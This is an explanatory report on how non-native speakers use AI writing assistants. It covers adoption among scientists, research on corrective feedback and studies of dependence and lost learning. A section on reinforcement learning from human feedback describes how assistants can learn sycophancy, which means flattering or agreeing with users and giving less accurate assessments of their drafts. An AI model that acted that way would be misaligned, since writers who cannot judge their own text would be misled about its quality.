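# Risks for non-native speakers who rely on AI assistants for writing and advice

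## Who the non-native users are and why they turn to assistants

Many non-native speakers (people using a language other than their first) now use AI assistants to help them write, study and deal with officials. These assistants include chatbots such as ChatGPT and writing tools that run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more of it. An assistant can correct a letter in seconds, often for free. But people who rely on one may stop learning, lose their own writing style, or be suspected of cheating by a teacher. Those who find the language hard to read may also have trouble judging whether an answer is good or a compliment is deserved. Most of the research concerns English.

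A person's first language (L1) is the one they grew up with, and a second language (L2) is any language they learned later, even if it is their third or fourth. Proficiency is how well someone can use a language. Many schools and examiners grade it on the CEFR, a European scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. Someone at A2 can get through a short routine exchange in a shop, while someone at C1 can write a well-organised report on a complicated subject.

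### A disputed label

Who counts as a non-native speaker depends on how "native speaker" is defined. In *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021) reviewed the definitions linguists use and found that they differ. Some researchers define the term by language history, meaning which language a person learned first, at what age and in what setting. Others define it by proficiency, and others by identity, so that a young person can count as a native speaker of a heritage language without speaking it fluently.

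A person can be a native speaker in one of these senses and not in another. One profile in the paper describes Amy, who was born in Hong Kong, moved to Toronto at two and spoke only Cantonese until preschool. At 23 she uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents, and does not consider herself fluent in Cantonese. She learned English second, but calls it effectively her only language. Cheng and colleagues want researchers to drop "native speaker" and state which of these senses they mean. There is also a moral objection. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* quotes a description of "native-speakerism" in language teaching as a neoracist ideology that falsely ranks some teachers as culturally superior to others.

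The objections are sound, but the label is hard to avoid because most of the available studies use it to compare groups. It does the least harm when it refers only to a person's language history, not to how well they write. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. They asked people for "the language(s) you learnt to speak at home as a child", and conceded that even this is difficult to pin down in a country like Nigeria.

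Non-native users may have little in common besides the label. A school pupil at A2 writes a homework paragraph only to learn the language. A doctoral student at C1 has largely learned it and needs to get an article accepted. A migrant may speak the language all day at work and still struggle to write the firm letter she needs to get her deposit back from her landlord. An assistant that writes the whole text defeats the pupil's purpose but may serve the migrant's well.

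### Four uses

People bring assistants at least four kinds of request, and each goes wrong in its own way.

- Correcting a draft. The writer has a text and wants the errors out of it. If the assistant shows its changes, the writer can check them one at a time and perhaps learn from them.
- Rewriting or generating text. The writer asks for a more academic version, or describes in a few words (sometimes in the first language) what a letter should say. The wording is now mostly the model's.
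- Judging a draft. "Is this good enough to send?" The text stays as it was and the writer gets a verdict, often with no other reader at hand to compare it with.
- Giving advice on a matter outside language, such as a visa, a rash or a rent increase. A mistake here costs money or legal status, however good the grammar.

Published usage figures don't clearly separate these uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 10.6% of a sample of messages as editing or critiquing text the user had supplied, and another 4.5% as translation. The first category combines requests like "fix my grammar" with requests like "is this any good?", so it doesn't show how many people wanted a verdict. It does show that much writing help starts from the user's own words. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that about two thirds of writing requests at work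 are for changes to existing text.

Conversation records show requests for advice more clearly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about 200,000 conversations. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and users in the four countries also asked about health, religion and earning money online. The participants all did paid online micro-work, so they are not representative of their countries. In *The News Says, the Bot Says* (2025), a study of people reading news with a chatbot's help, one immigrant asked the chatbot in Chinese how to find an affordable apartment. Such questions can have high stakes. Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, a column for the New York outlet Documented, discusses a report by the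 testing company Vals AI in which AI tools frequently gave incomplete advice on immigration law.

### What writing in a second language costs

The best data are on scientists. Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental researchers of eight nationalities between June and October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They grouped the nationalities by national income and average English proficiency to separate the effect of language from that of income. The table gives their estimates for early-career researchers who had published one paper in English.

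| | Moderate-proficiency nationalities | Low-proficiency nationalities | Native English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 46.6% | 90.8% | baseline |
| Extra time to write a paper | 50.6% | 29.8% | baseline |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | 93.7% | 38.0% | baseline |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 38.1% | 35.9% | 14.4% |
| Often or always asked to improve the English in revision | 42.5% | 42.6% | 3.4% |

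The low-proficiency group needs less extra writing time than the moderate one, but the ranges around the two estimates overlap, so the order probably means little. For a doctoral student, the slower reading alone can take as many as 19 extra working days a year. Non-native speakers estimated that they would read and write the same papers faster in their first language than native English speakers do in English, which suggests that the language causes the delay.

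These times are recollections, and the first-language times are guesses at how long it would have taken to write papers that were never written. The gap in writing time also disappears among researchers with longer publication records. Amano and colleagues suspect this is because those who could not keep pace had left research before the survey, though it might also mean that people catch up.

No evidence this precise exists for tenants or job applicants. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) asked students an open question about their biggest sources of stress. Three quarters of those who answered mentioned social life, language or communication. Most of these students rated their own English as good or excellent.

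### Who has taken up assistants

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, analysed more than two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024. They estimated the share of sentences in each article that were typical of a language model rather than of human writing. This share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in articles from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in those from English-speaking countries. The starting figures predate ChatGPT, so a few points of any estimate are probably noise, and the changes are more reliable than the levels. After controls for journal, field and other features of the articles, the rise was about two percentage points larger in the non-English-speaking group. This modest average covers very different countries. The share grew by 3.5 points in the Netherlands,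 where English is excellent, and by 10.2 points in China.

Scientists with fewer publications and citations generally showed larger increases. But seniority made almost no difference among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, who usually write the initial draft, as one would expect if the difficulty of drafting in English drives adoption.

Liu and colleagues, though, recorded the country where an author works and not the author's first language, so a Korean postdoc in Boston counts as English-speaking. If such researchers use assistants heavily, the true gap between native and non-native writers is wider than the gap between countries. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that Lin and Zhu compared native and non-native speakers directly and found significantly more AI-assisted writing among the non-native speakers. Journal policies seem to have made little difference.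 He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals, 70% of which had adopted policies on AI, and found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as much in journals with a policy as in those without.

Beyond science, the figures are larger and harder to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion. Over half of active users mainly write to it in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That share doesn't measure how many users are non-native speakers, since it includes Brazilians who chat in Portuguese, their first language, but not those who mainly use English to get help with English essays. Using assistants in English is common among non-native speakers who write for a living or study abroad. *Surveying Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues,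 2025) covered 301 writers born in 49 countries; 73% used chatbots, and more than nine in ten of those did so mainly in English. Of the 60 students in the survey by Nourian and colleagues, 46 wrote to assistants only in English and two used their native language.

### The case for assistance

Without an assistant, some non-native writers may have no editor. In the 2021 survey, Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors, and Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian researchers tended to ask someone for a favour. Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers did neither for most of their papers. Taubenheim, a German-speaking research-integrity consultant who has worked as a managing editor, says professional editing is too expensive for many authors. A good human editor may be better than the software, but these authors cannot get one. For this reason, Amano and colleagues urged journals and universities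 to allow AI proofreading. Many writers get this help free, and 65% of the chatbot users Ivanova and colleagues surveyed had no paid subscription.

Non-native speakers may also turn to assistants so that their ideas are judged fairly. Taubenheim cites an experiment in which readers rated the scientific quality of abstracts higher when the English sounded native, although the content was identical. *Science over language* criticizes reviewers and editors for often mistaking imperfect English for weak science. If they do, an assistant that corrects the English removes a penalty unrelated to the research and gives readers work that a journal might otherwise have rejected.

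Output figures fit this argument. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed authors across three preprint repositories and compared those whose abstracts began to show signs of AI help with similar authors whose abstracts did not. Adoption was associated with 43% to 89% more manuscripts for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, depending on the repository, and 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to language, and people may take up a new tool just when they have more to publish, so the assistant may not have caused the difference. Kwon and Yang, cited in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), found that the growth in computer science publications had not closed the gap between native and non-native scholars.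 *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which also looked at participation from non-English-speaking regions, concluded that the overall effect on research has been limited so far.

Non-native speakers may also turn to assistants to relieve anxiety, though the evidence for this is thinner. In the 2021 survey, about half of the early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always avoided giving talks in English because of the language. The closest evidence on writing is from *When Technologies Are Not Enough* (2025), a study of domestic workers. An immigrant in the study explained that telling clients everything by message left time to use a translation app calmly. An assistant offers the same privacy, even for repeated questions about the same point of grammar, and can also explain its answers.

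Assistants also work at any hour. In the survey by Nourian and colleagues, 56 students used AI to cope with life in the United States. Of these, 48 used it for practical matters such as visas and paperwork, and 48 used it for academic work in English. One student compared it to first aid. Another said that a friend has to be free and have the emotional capacity to listen. On a five-point scale, users rated its usefulness at 4.27 for academic problems and 4.04 for practical ones. These ratings reflect how useful the help seemed to students, who may not learn for months that an answer about a visa was wrong.

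Critics of assistance can accept all of this. In *The Temptations and Risks Posed to Multilingual Communicators Posed By Generative AI*, an appeal to colleagues at MIT, the lecturer Grunwald (2026) grants that the temptation is understandable but fears that students who let AI fix their English will never learn enough to manage without it. The case for assistance also assumes that the assistant gives users an accurate picture of their work.

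### How training on approval can teach a model to please

The way companies train assistants gives some reason to doubt that. After a model has learned from text, its developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well on that prediction. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards approval, which usually but not always goes along with quality. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* summarises Juzek and Ward's argument that assistants overuse certain words because raters liked how they sounded. Training can distort feedback on a draft in the same way. If raters tend to prefer an encouraging assessment to an accurate but unwelcome one, the model learns to agree with, flatter or spare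 the user even when that makes its feedback less accurate. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and have developed ways to measure it.

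## Feedback: what helps second-language writers improve

Teachers corrected second-language writing long before AI assistants did, and researchers have argued for thirty years over whether correction teaches students anything. Few doubt that a writer can use corrections to produce a cleaner second draft, but they disagree about whether her writing will still be better a month later, on a new topic and before anyone has marked it. The cleaner draft may be enough for a doctoral student with an article to publish, but a school pupil at A2 level needs the lasting improvement.

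### One sentence corrected in four ways

Corrective feedback tells a writer that something in the text is wrong, with or without supplying the right form. In *A typology of written corrective feedback types*, Ellis classified the kinds that teachers use and illustrated several with a learner's story about a dog that steals a bone. One sentence, slightly shortened here, reads *The dog was going through bridge.* The preposition is wrong and an article is missing. A teacher could respond in any of four ways.

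| Kind of feedback | What the teacher does | What the writer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | Crosses out *through* and writes *over a* | Copy the right form |
| Indirect marking | Underlines *through* and puts a caret before *bridge* | Work out what is wrong and find the right form |
| Explanation of the rule | Notes that *over* is for crossing a surface and *through* for going inside something, and that a thing needs *a* at its first mention | Apply the two rules to the sentence |
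| Reformulation | Rewrites the whole text as a native speaker might put it: *The dog was crossing a bridge* | Compare the versions, find the changes and decide which to accept |

Direct correction requires the least work from the writer. Ellis points out that this helps writers who don't know the correct form, but may also make them less likely to retain the correction. Reformulation requires more work than it seems to, because the writer can't tell from the new sentence whether a change corrected an error. For example, *going over a bridge* is good English, so changing it to *crossing* corrects nothing. In an experiment by Sachs and Polio that Ellis describes, learners spent 20 minutes studying either a corrected or a reformulated version of their own story, then revised the story the next day without that version. Both groups did better than a control group, and the learners who had seen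 marked corrections wrote more accurately than those who had seen reformulations. However, reformulation also addresses style and organisation, which an error count doesn't measure.

Teachers choose how much to correct as well as how to correct it. They can mark every error in the text, which is called unfocused feedback, or only one or two types, such as article errors, which is called focused feedback.

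### The dispute over grammar correction

In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, John Truscott (1996) argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar in students' writing, because the studies he reviewed had found that it did not make their later writing more accurate. He did not object to comments on content, organisation or clarity. In one of the studies, Semke divided students of German into four groups for ten weeks. One group received comments on content, another received corrections, a third received both, and the fourth had to correct errors that Semke had pointed out. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the students who received only comments on content wrote more fluently than the others. In a study by Sheppard, students who received error correction ended up using fewer subordinate clauses. Sheppard thought they had simplified their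 sentences for fear of making mistakes.

Truscott thought teachers should expect such results. Learners acquire some structures in a fairly fixed order, whatever order the syllabus follows, so teachers may correct an error before learners can use the correction. Learners may remember the rule for a while without it affecting how they write. Correction also takes up time that the class could use for writing.

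Dana Ferris replied to Truscott in 1999, arguing that correction can help some students when it is "selective, prioritized, and clear", according to *Written Corrective Feedback*, Meng's review of the studies that followed Truscott's article. Ferris also thought the existing studies were too few and too weak to justify abandoning correction. Several had no uncorrected group for comparison. In one, every group received some kind of marking. The students who got the least were given a count of errors beside each line, and Truscott treated them as though they had received no marking.

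Later experiments included an uncorrected group for comparison. Bitchener (2008) asked 75 intermediate learners of English to describe pictures and corrected only two uses of articles, *a* for something new and *the* for something already mentioned. Three groups received direct correction, two of them with an explanation as well, and a fourth received no correction. Two months later, all three corrected groups were still using these articles more accurately than the fourth. But in an experiment by Truscott and Hsu (2008), students who used corrections to improve a draft did no better than uncorrected students on a new piece of writing.

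Ferris (2010), in *Second Language Writing Research and Written Corrective Feedback in SLA*, suggested that the two sides had been asking different questions. Researchers on language acquisition want to know whether correction helps people learn a particular feature, and researchers on writing want to know whether it improves their texts. Evidence that correction improves texts may therefore not answer the acquisition researchers' question.

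Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, have not ended the dispute. Most report an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the number of standard deviations by which the corrected group's average score exceeds the uncorrected group's. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. In a common guide for second-language research, 0.40 is a small effect, 0.70 is medium and 1.00 is large.

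In a later article, *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, Truscott asked why the averages differ so much. He compared his own with those of Russell and Spada, Biber and colleagues, and Kang and Han, whose *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy* (2015) combined 21 studies. The last column gives his explanation for each figure.

| Meta-analysis | Average effect (*d*) | Studies behind the average |
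|---|---|---|
| Russell and Spada (2006) | 1.16 | Include three in which learners only corrected a text in front of them |
| Biber and colleagues (2011) | 0.88 | Exclude comparisons of correction with comments on content |
| Kang and Han (2015) | 0.54 | Mix realistic writing with artificial exercises and tests |
| Truscott (2007) | −0.155 | Five studies of students using the language to express their own ideas |

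The highest figure is not good evidence of learning, because the three studies of correcting a text had effects between 1.25 and 2.18 and pulled the average up. Russell and Spada also entered one result as 0.74 when it was −0.74. Truscott's own figure has weaknesses too. It rests on five studies selected by a strict rule, and he says that he is biased and wrote the article to show that correction does not work.

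Kao and Wible's meta-analysis is more useful because it separates focused from unfocused correction. Focused correction had an effect of 0.76 on immediate tests and 0.80 on later ones, while unfocused correction had a negligible effect. Truscott objects that most of the focused studies concerned a very simple rule and tested learners on the same kind of exercise they had practised. The one study with more realistic tests had an effect near the bottom of the "small" range. He also points out that effects shrink the longer correction continues, though the longer studies tend to take place in real classrooms and set harder tests, so length itself may not be the cause.

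The evidence that correction helps second-language writers improve is strongest for feedback on one simple rule at a time and weakest for feedback on every error at once, which is what an AI assistant usually gives when someone asks it to fix a text.

### Why noticing and repair might matter

Researchers who favour correction use two ideas to explain how it works. Schmidt argued in 1990 that learners need to notice a form, and how it differs from their own, to acquire it. Swain emphasised output, the language learners produce themselves. By trying to say something, they discover what they don't know how to say and test their guesses about how the language works. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, use both ideas to explain why a good teacher may hold the answer back. A learner who sees a line under *through* has to ask what is wrong with it and perhaps try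 *across* or *over*. If the teacher writes in *over*, the learner can copy it without thinking about the mistake.

Studies of spoken lessons support this up to a point. Lyster and Ranta compared the ways teachers respond to errors in conversation. Recasts, in which the teacher repeats what the student said in correct form, were the least likely to get students to repair an error. Students corrected themselves more often when the teacher prompted them to try again.

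The theory has less support in writing. It implies that indirect marking should teach more than direct correction, but Ellis found that comparisons of the two gave very mixed results. In a study by Chandler that Meng describes, students wrote the next assignment more accurately after either direct correction or plain underlining than after notes on the type of error. Most of them preferred direct correction because it was easiest. The best support for the theory comes from Sheen's experiment on the use of articles ("a" and "the"). Correction worked well at first both with and without an explanation, but students who received an explanation did better in a new piece of writing two weeks later.

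Learners also need some knowledge of the language to correct their own errors. Frantzen and Rissel, whom Truscott cites, found that learners who knew exactly where an error was usually couldn't say what it was. Nassaji has warned that learners who do produce the right form may only be repeating it. Correction may not work at all for some errors. Nassaji, who studied feedback that teachers and learners discuss together, concluded that its effect may depend on the point of grammar. In a 2005 experiment by Bitchener and colleagues, direct correction and a five-minute conversation improved learners' use of the past tense and of *the*, but not of prepositions, which follow fewer rules. A learner who writes about going *through* a bridge may therefore learn less from a note on that preposition than from one on articles.

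Krashen goes further than any of these critics. An article in HLT Magazine quotes his view that correction only helps people "fine-tune and adjust" grammar rules they have learned consciously, which he considers separate from the knowledge they draw on when they use a language fluently. Other linguists have attacked his theory as a whole, and some alternatives to noticing are more favorable to correction. An article from TESL Ontario, an association of English teachers, presents noticing alongside skill acquisition theory, in which practice gradually turns a rule into a habit, and sociocultural theory, in which people learn through interaction with others. Ellis makes a more modest claim that these disagreements don't undermine, which is that feedback can only have an effect if the student attends to it.

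### What trials of AI feedback have measured

Fujieda (2026) notes that studies of AI feedback commonly record which suggestions writers accept, how often they revise and whether the text improves. These measures describe how writers use a tool, but a writer can accept every suggestion without learning from any of them.

*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early trials that tested students on a new essay as well as on their revisions. According to West Side Spirit's *Can AI Really Help You Become a Better Writer?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 200 German high school students to receive AI feedback on the draft of an English essay, while 250 others revised without feedback. Meyer had instructed the model to give criticism without praise. The students who received feedback wrote better revisions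 and said they felt more motivated to revise. When everyone then wrote an essay on a new topic, the two groups did equally well.

Meyer and colleagues tested a single round of feedback, and few teachers would expect one marked essay to change how a student writes. They also didn't include a group that received human feedback. Their trial shows that AI comments helped students revise more than no feedback did, but it doesn't estimate the effect of receiving such comments for a whole term.

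A later trial with a stronger comparison had a similar result. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 354 students in an American economics course. Teaching assistants commented on half the first drafts in the usual way. For the other half, a system called FeedbackWriter suggested comments, which the teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore. Revised essays improved by 23 percentage points with the suggestions and by 17 without them, an effect of *d* = 0.50 after adjustments. On a test after the revision, students averaged 59% with the suggestions and 56% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

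The students were not specifically second-language writers, and both the essays and the test were about economics. The trial is still relevant to noticing and repair because FeedbackWriter's comments mostly withheld the answer. A student who had overlooked the sellers' share of a tax, for example, would get a question about who bears its burden. This is the right way to teach according to the theory, but it did not raise test scores. Lu and colleagues suggest the reason is that students practised each idea only once, which may also explain the result in Germany. A GPT-4o scorer graded the drafts and agreed with a human expert on about 85% of judgments in a sample of 60 essays.

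*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students who received AI feedback performed slightly better on average than those who received human feedback (*g* = 0.25, where *g* is a measure similar to *d*), but the confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the true average could be anything from a small disadvantage for AI to a fair-sized advantage. A separate analysis of the studies on language and writing gave similar results, though they varied widely between studies. These findings don't prove that a chatbot equals a teacher. They also aren't evidence of better writing weeks later, because the outcome measured, "learning performance", is too broad.

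The evidence on that question is discouraging so far. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis in the journal *Assessing Writing*, found no significant effect of ChatGPT feedback and only small transfer of learning to new writing tasks. Delayed tests do not always measure this transfer. In *Direct vs. Reformulation Feedback through ChatGPT on EFL Learners’ Writings* (2025), 27 university students received either direct or reformulation feedback, and both kinds improved their immediate revisions. Two weeks later the students revised the same text again without support, which tested whether they remembered the corrections more than whether they could avoid the errors elsewhere.

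An average also doesn't show what the comments are about. The review *AI Feedback to L2 Writers* found AI effective on grammar, vocabulary and clarity, but less reliable on argument, the conventions of a discipline and awareness of the audience. Lu and colleagues cite a blind comparison in which students rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing and less than 20% of their instructors' comments. The average may therefore understate how much a teacher can help a writer whose grammar is already good.

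Teachers' corrections rarely improve new writing either, so this counts less against assistants than it might seem to. Meyer and colleagues compared AI feedback with no feedback, which is the realistic alternative for a Nepali or Bangladeshi researcher who has no editor.

### How assistants correct

Šekrst and Kovačić think that AI assistants correct grammar well but are weaker at a more important part of a teacher's job, helping students use the technical terms of their field. They gave six models 15 English sentences containing 39 common grammatical errors, and every model corrected at least 38. Another five sentences were grammatical but used everyday wording where a biotechnology student should use technical terms, such as *heart and blood vessel diseases* instead of *cardiovascular diseases*. GPT-4o did worst on these, finding 2 of 19 terms, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each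 found 15.

GPT-4o made up most of the difference when the prompt named the discipline, the topic and the required style, going from 4 of 18 terms to 17. But a teacher wrote that prompt, and a student who thinks *heart and blood vessel diseases* is fine has no reason to ask about it.

Šekrst and Kovačić also entered the 20 sentences into ChatGPT without any instructions, as a student might, and it returned corrected versions without explanations. They compare this to a recast. The student is given the phrase *cardiovascular diseases* at once, without having looked for it or learned why the first version was unsuitable, and may well write the first version again next time. *Clause Encounters* did not test whether students forget such corrections, and the evidence against recasts comes from conversation, where students cannot go back and reread the teacher's version. A student who chooses to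 can compare two written versions side by side. In the main test, the researchers' prompt asked for explanations, and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave them, so a different prompt can probably change the habit of immediate reformulation.

*Annotating Learner Errors for Automated Feedback* (2025) notes that other automated writing tools also favour direct corrections that the user accepts with a click, a design meant for finishing a text, not learning from it. The researchers built a system that chose its comments from templates. When no template suited an error, the system tended to pick a poor one instead of leaving the error alone, as Ferris's selective correction would sometimes require.

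Reformulation also has the drawback of mixing error correction with changes of style. Woollaston, Flanagan and Ogata (2026) separated the two in *Accurate but Natural?*. Over four months, 120 Japanese pupils aged 14 to 16 wrote short diary entries in a chatbot called Penny, which gave feedback only after they had written at least 100 characters. A language model produced two versions of each of the 3,830 unassisted first drafts, one that corrected only the errors and another that rewrote the text in natural English. In an entry about broken glasses, one pupil wrote "I god scolded by my mom." The first version changed *god* to *got*, and in the second the mother "gave me a real earful about it".

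The accuracy gap is the difference between the draft and the corrected version, and it covers structures that pupils tried to use and got wrong. It was largest for *the*, but pupils also had trouble with *would*, *could* and the *-s* in *he plays*. The idiomatic gap is the difference between the corrected and the natural version, and it covers structures that pupils used correctly but too often or too rarely. For example, pupils made few errors with *-ing* forms but used them much less than the model did. The natural versions used *would* more than four times as often as the corrected ones and *can* about half as often, and their sentences averaged 14 words instead of 8.

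An error count misses this second gap because a pupil who avoids a difficult structure never gets it wrong. Woollaston and colleagues recommend explanation and practice for articles, and more reading and encouragement for *-ing* forms, which pupils can already produce. The analysis left out the pupils' chats with Penny and their later revisions, so it identifies what they need but not whether the feedback helped.

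The idiomatic gap also depends on what the model produces as natural English. The researchers checked only some of its output by hand and had no versions by native speakers to compare with it. Although they told the model not to add content, its natural version of the glasses story includes a promise to be more careful, which the pupil never mentioned. A pupil who asked an assistant for natural English would get the corrected verb, the idiom and the promise together, with nothing to show which change corrected a mistake.

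## Dependence: when help with a text replaces learning the language

A pupil who copies an AI assistant's natural-sounding version of her diary entry every week will hand in better entries whether or not her English improves. She has become dependent on the assistant if relying on it leaves her less able, or less willing, to write without it. She can use an assistant, and even rely on it, without becoming dependent, just as someone can count on a spelling checker to catch typing mistakes and still spell well. Counting how often she opens the assistant won't show whether she is dependent, because dependence concerns what she can do without it.

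### Delegation or dependence

An adult who already writes English well can get worse at it by relying on an assistant. A learner rarely gets worse, because she is still having lessons, but she can finish the year having improved less than she would have by practising without an assistant. The most informative experiments therefore compare people who had an assistant with people who practised without one.

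*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of how people use AI, helps to separate dependence from reasonable delegation. It tracks each person's cognitive capital, which is the ability to reason and check work unaided, and cognitive debt, which is the accumulated AI-assisted output that the person could not have reproduced, verified or corrected alone. Practice can reduce this debt. Using AI only as a tutor, while still doing the reasoning oneself, does not count as substitution in the model. The model does not measure anyone's actual skills, but it suggests a workable test: whether the user could check the work she has handed over.

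Suppose a chemist at C1 level drafts her papers for publication in English, asks an assistant to polish them and checks the result against her data. If the assistant changes "may slow the reaction" to "slows the reaction", she notices. Delegating the polishing is reasonable because she knows the chemistry and reads English well enough to catch such changes. After five years her unaided prose may be clumsier than it was, which would make her dependent by the definition above, but this matters little as long as nobody asks her to write without help.

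A first-year student who must write an examination in English next summer needs practice composing sentences. He loses that practice when an assistant writes them for him, even if he checks its work carefully and every sentence is right. Whether relying on an assistant does harm depends on what the person will need to do later, which the assistant usually doesn't know.

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, also argues against measuring reliance by how often students use AI. He surveyed 382 students at an American university and sorted them by how much control they kept over their ideas and how critically they checked the output.

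| Type of reliance | Share of students | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% | Uses AI for a chosen purpose, verifies the output and keeps full control |
| Instrumental | 30.9% | Limits AI to mechanical tasks such as outlining and revising sentences |
| Dialogic | 30.4% | Develops ideas in conversation with AI but remains the author |
| Dependent | 4.5% | Hands over whole writing tasks and checks little |

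The students described their own habits, so the dependent group may be larger than 4.5%. The survey also didn't focus on non-native speakers, for whom the categories may work differently. Revising sentences is mechanical for a fluent writer, but it is a large part of what someone still learning where to put articles needs to learn. An "instrumental" user who never asks for a whole essay could therefore still become dependent in the sense used here.

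Hossain also found that strategic users scored lowest on the survey's measures of success. He attributes this to the questions, which were about what students achieved with AI and so gave low scores to anyone who chose to do more alone.

### How dependence could build up

Stepanyan argues in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Writing and Speaking Practices* that language skills may weaken unnoticed until a student needs them. Suppose a student thinks of a sentence in Korean and asks an assistant for the English. She doesn't search for the words, so she never finds out which ones she lacks, and theories of noticing and output hold that learning starts with discovering those gaps. She also gets less practice, so the next sentence is as hard as the last. When she compares her English with the model's, she trusts her own less and asks for help sooner. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026),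 a study of students' habits, calls a similar loop a "cognitive debt cycle", but presents it only as a possibility that its findings raise.

The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. Students seem to practise less when AI can do the work. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on problems that AI could solve, and students later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. FutureEd's *From the Field* quotes a researcher, Rismanchian, who suspects that something similar is happening in writing. He was discussing a working paper on word problems that didn't examine writing, so this is a guess.

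The claim that learners who practice less notice fewer errors rests mostly on theory, and there is some evidence against the further claim that they lose confidence. *Revising with Humans and AI* (Han and Wang, 2026) compared three classes of Chinese university students over six weeks. Students who received AI feedback ended with about as much confidence in their writing as those who received a teacher's feedback.

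People who already lack confidence may rely on AI more. Stepanyan cites a survey in which office workers said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. The drop was largest among those who trusted AI most and doubted themselves most. Hossain cites a study in which students handed work to AI because they thought it wrote better than they could. Both findings are self-reported, and neither shows that AI caused the self-doubt.

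### When the finished text hides the writer's ability

Teachers often see only a pupil's assisted work, so they may not notice that the pupil is falling behind. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared compositions by 90 secondary pupils in Hong Kong. In 2022, 44 of them wrote stories with early models such as GPT-2, which supplied a few sentences at a time. After ChatGPT's release, the other 46 wrote feature articles with later models that could produce a whole article. The pupils coloured every passage that AI had written or substantially revised, and two raters marked each composition for content, language and organisation.

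About a fifth of each group reached the top band. Outside the 30 best compositions in each group, pupils with the later models scored much higher, and near the bottom their marks were often almost double. Their content improved most and their language least. According to the abstract, weaker writers also used more varied vocabulary, but the detailed results show a larger vocabulary gain among stronger writers. Compositions with a larger share of AI text tended to get lower marks from the raters on all three criteria, although Susanto and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted the compositions by AI share and averaged the marks in small groups.

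The two groups wrote in different genres, which weakens the comparison. A struggling writer may find it easier to fill an article with relevant facts than to keep a plot going, so the higher marks may not be due entirely to the later models. The study also ranked pupils by their marks for the assisted compositions, with no unassisted writing to show who the weaker writers were. If less able pupils asked for more help, compositions with a larger AI share would tend to get lower marks even if the help did no harm.

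Susanto and colleagues did not measure learning, so they can't say whether any of these pupils became dependent. Their results do support the narrower concern that later models can raise a weak composition's marks enough to hide how much help its writer needs.

### Taking the tool away

Researchers have to remove the assistant and test people again to find out what they have learned. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, others had a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a third group had no AI.

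While they had access to the AI, students with the ordinary version improved their practice grades by 48% and those with the protective version by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access to it. The protective version largely avoided this harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, students who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned. This suggests that overconfidence, as well as self-doubt, can lead to dependence, because a student who thinks she has mastered something sees no reason to practise it.

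*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first of three experiments, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5 and others alone. Everyone was then given three more problems to solve without help. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and was more likely to skip a problem.

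Part of that gap came from the experiment's design. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve simple fractions, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying answers. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

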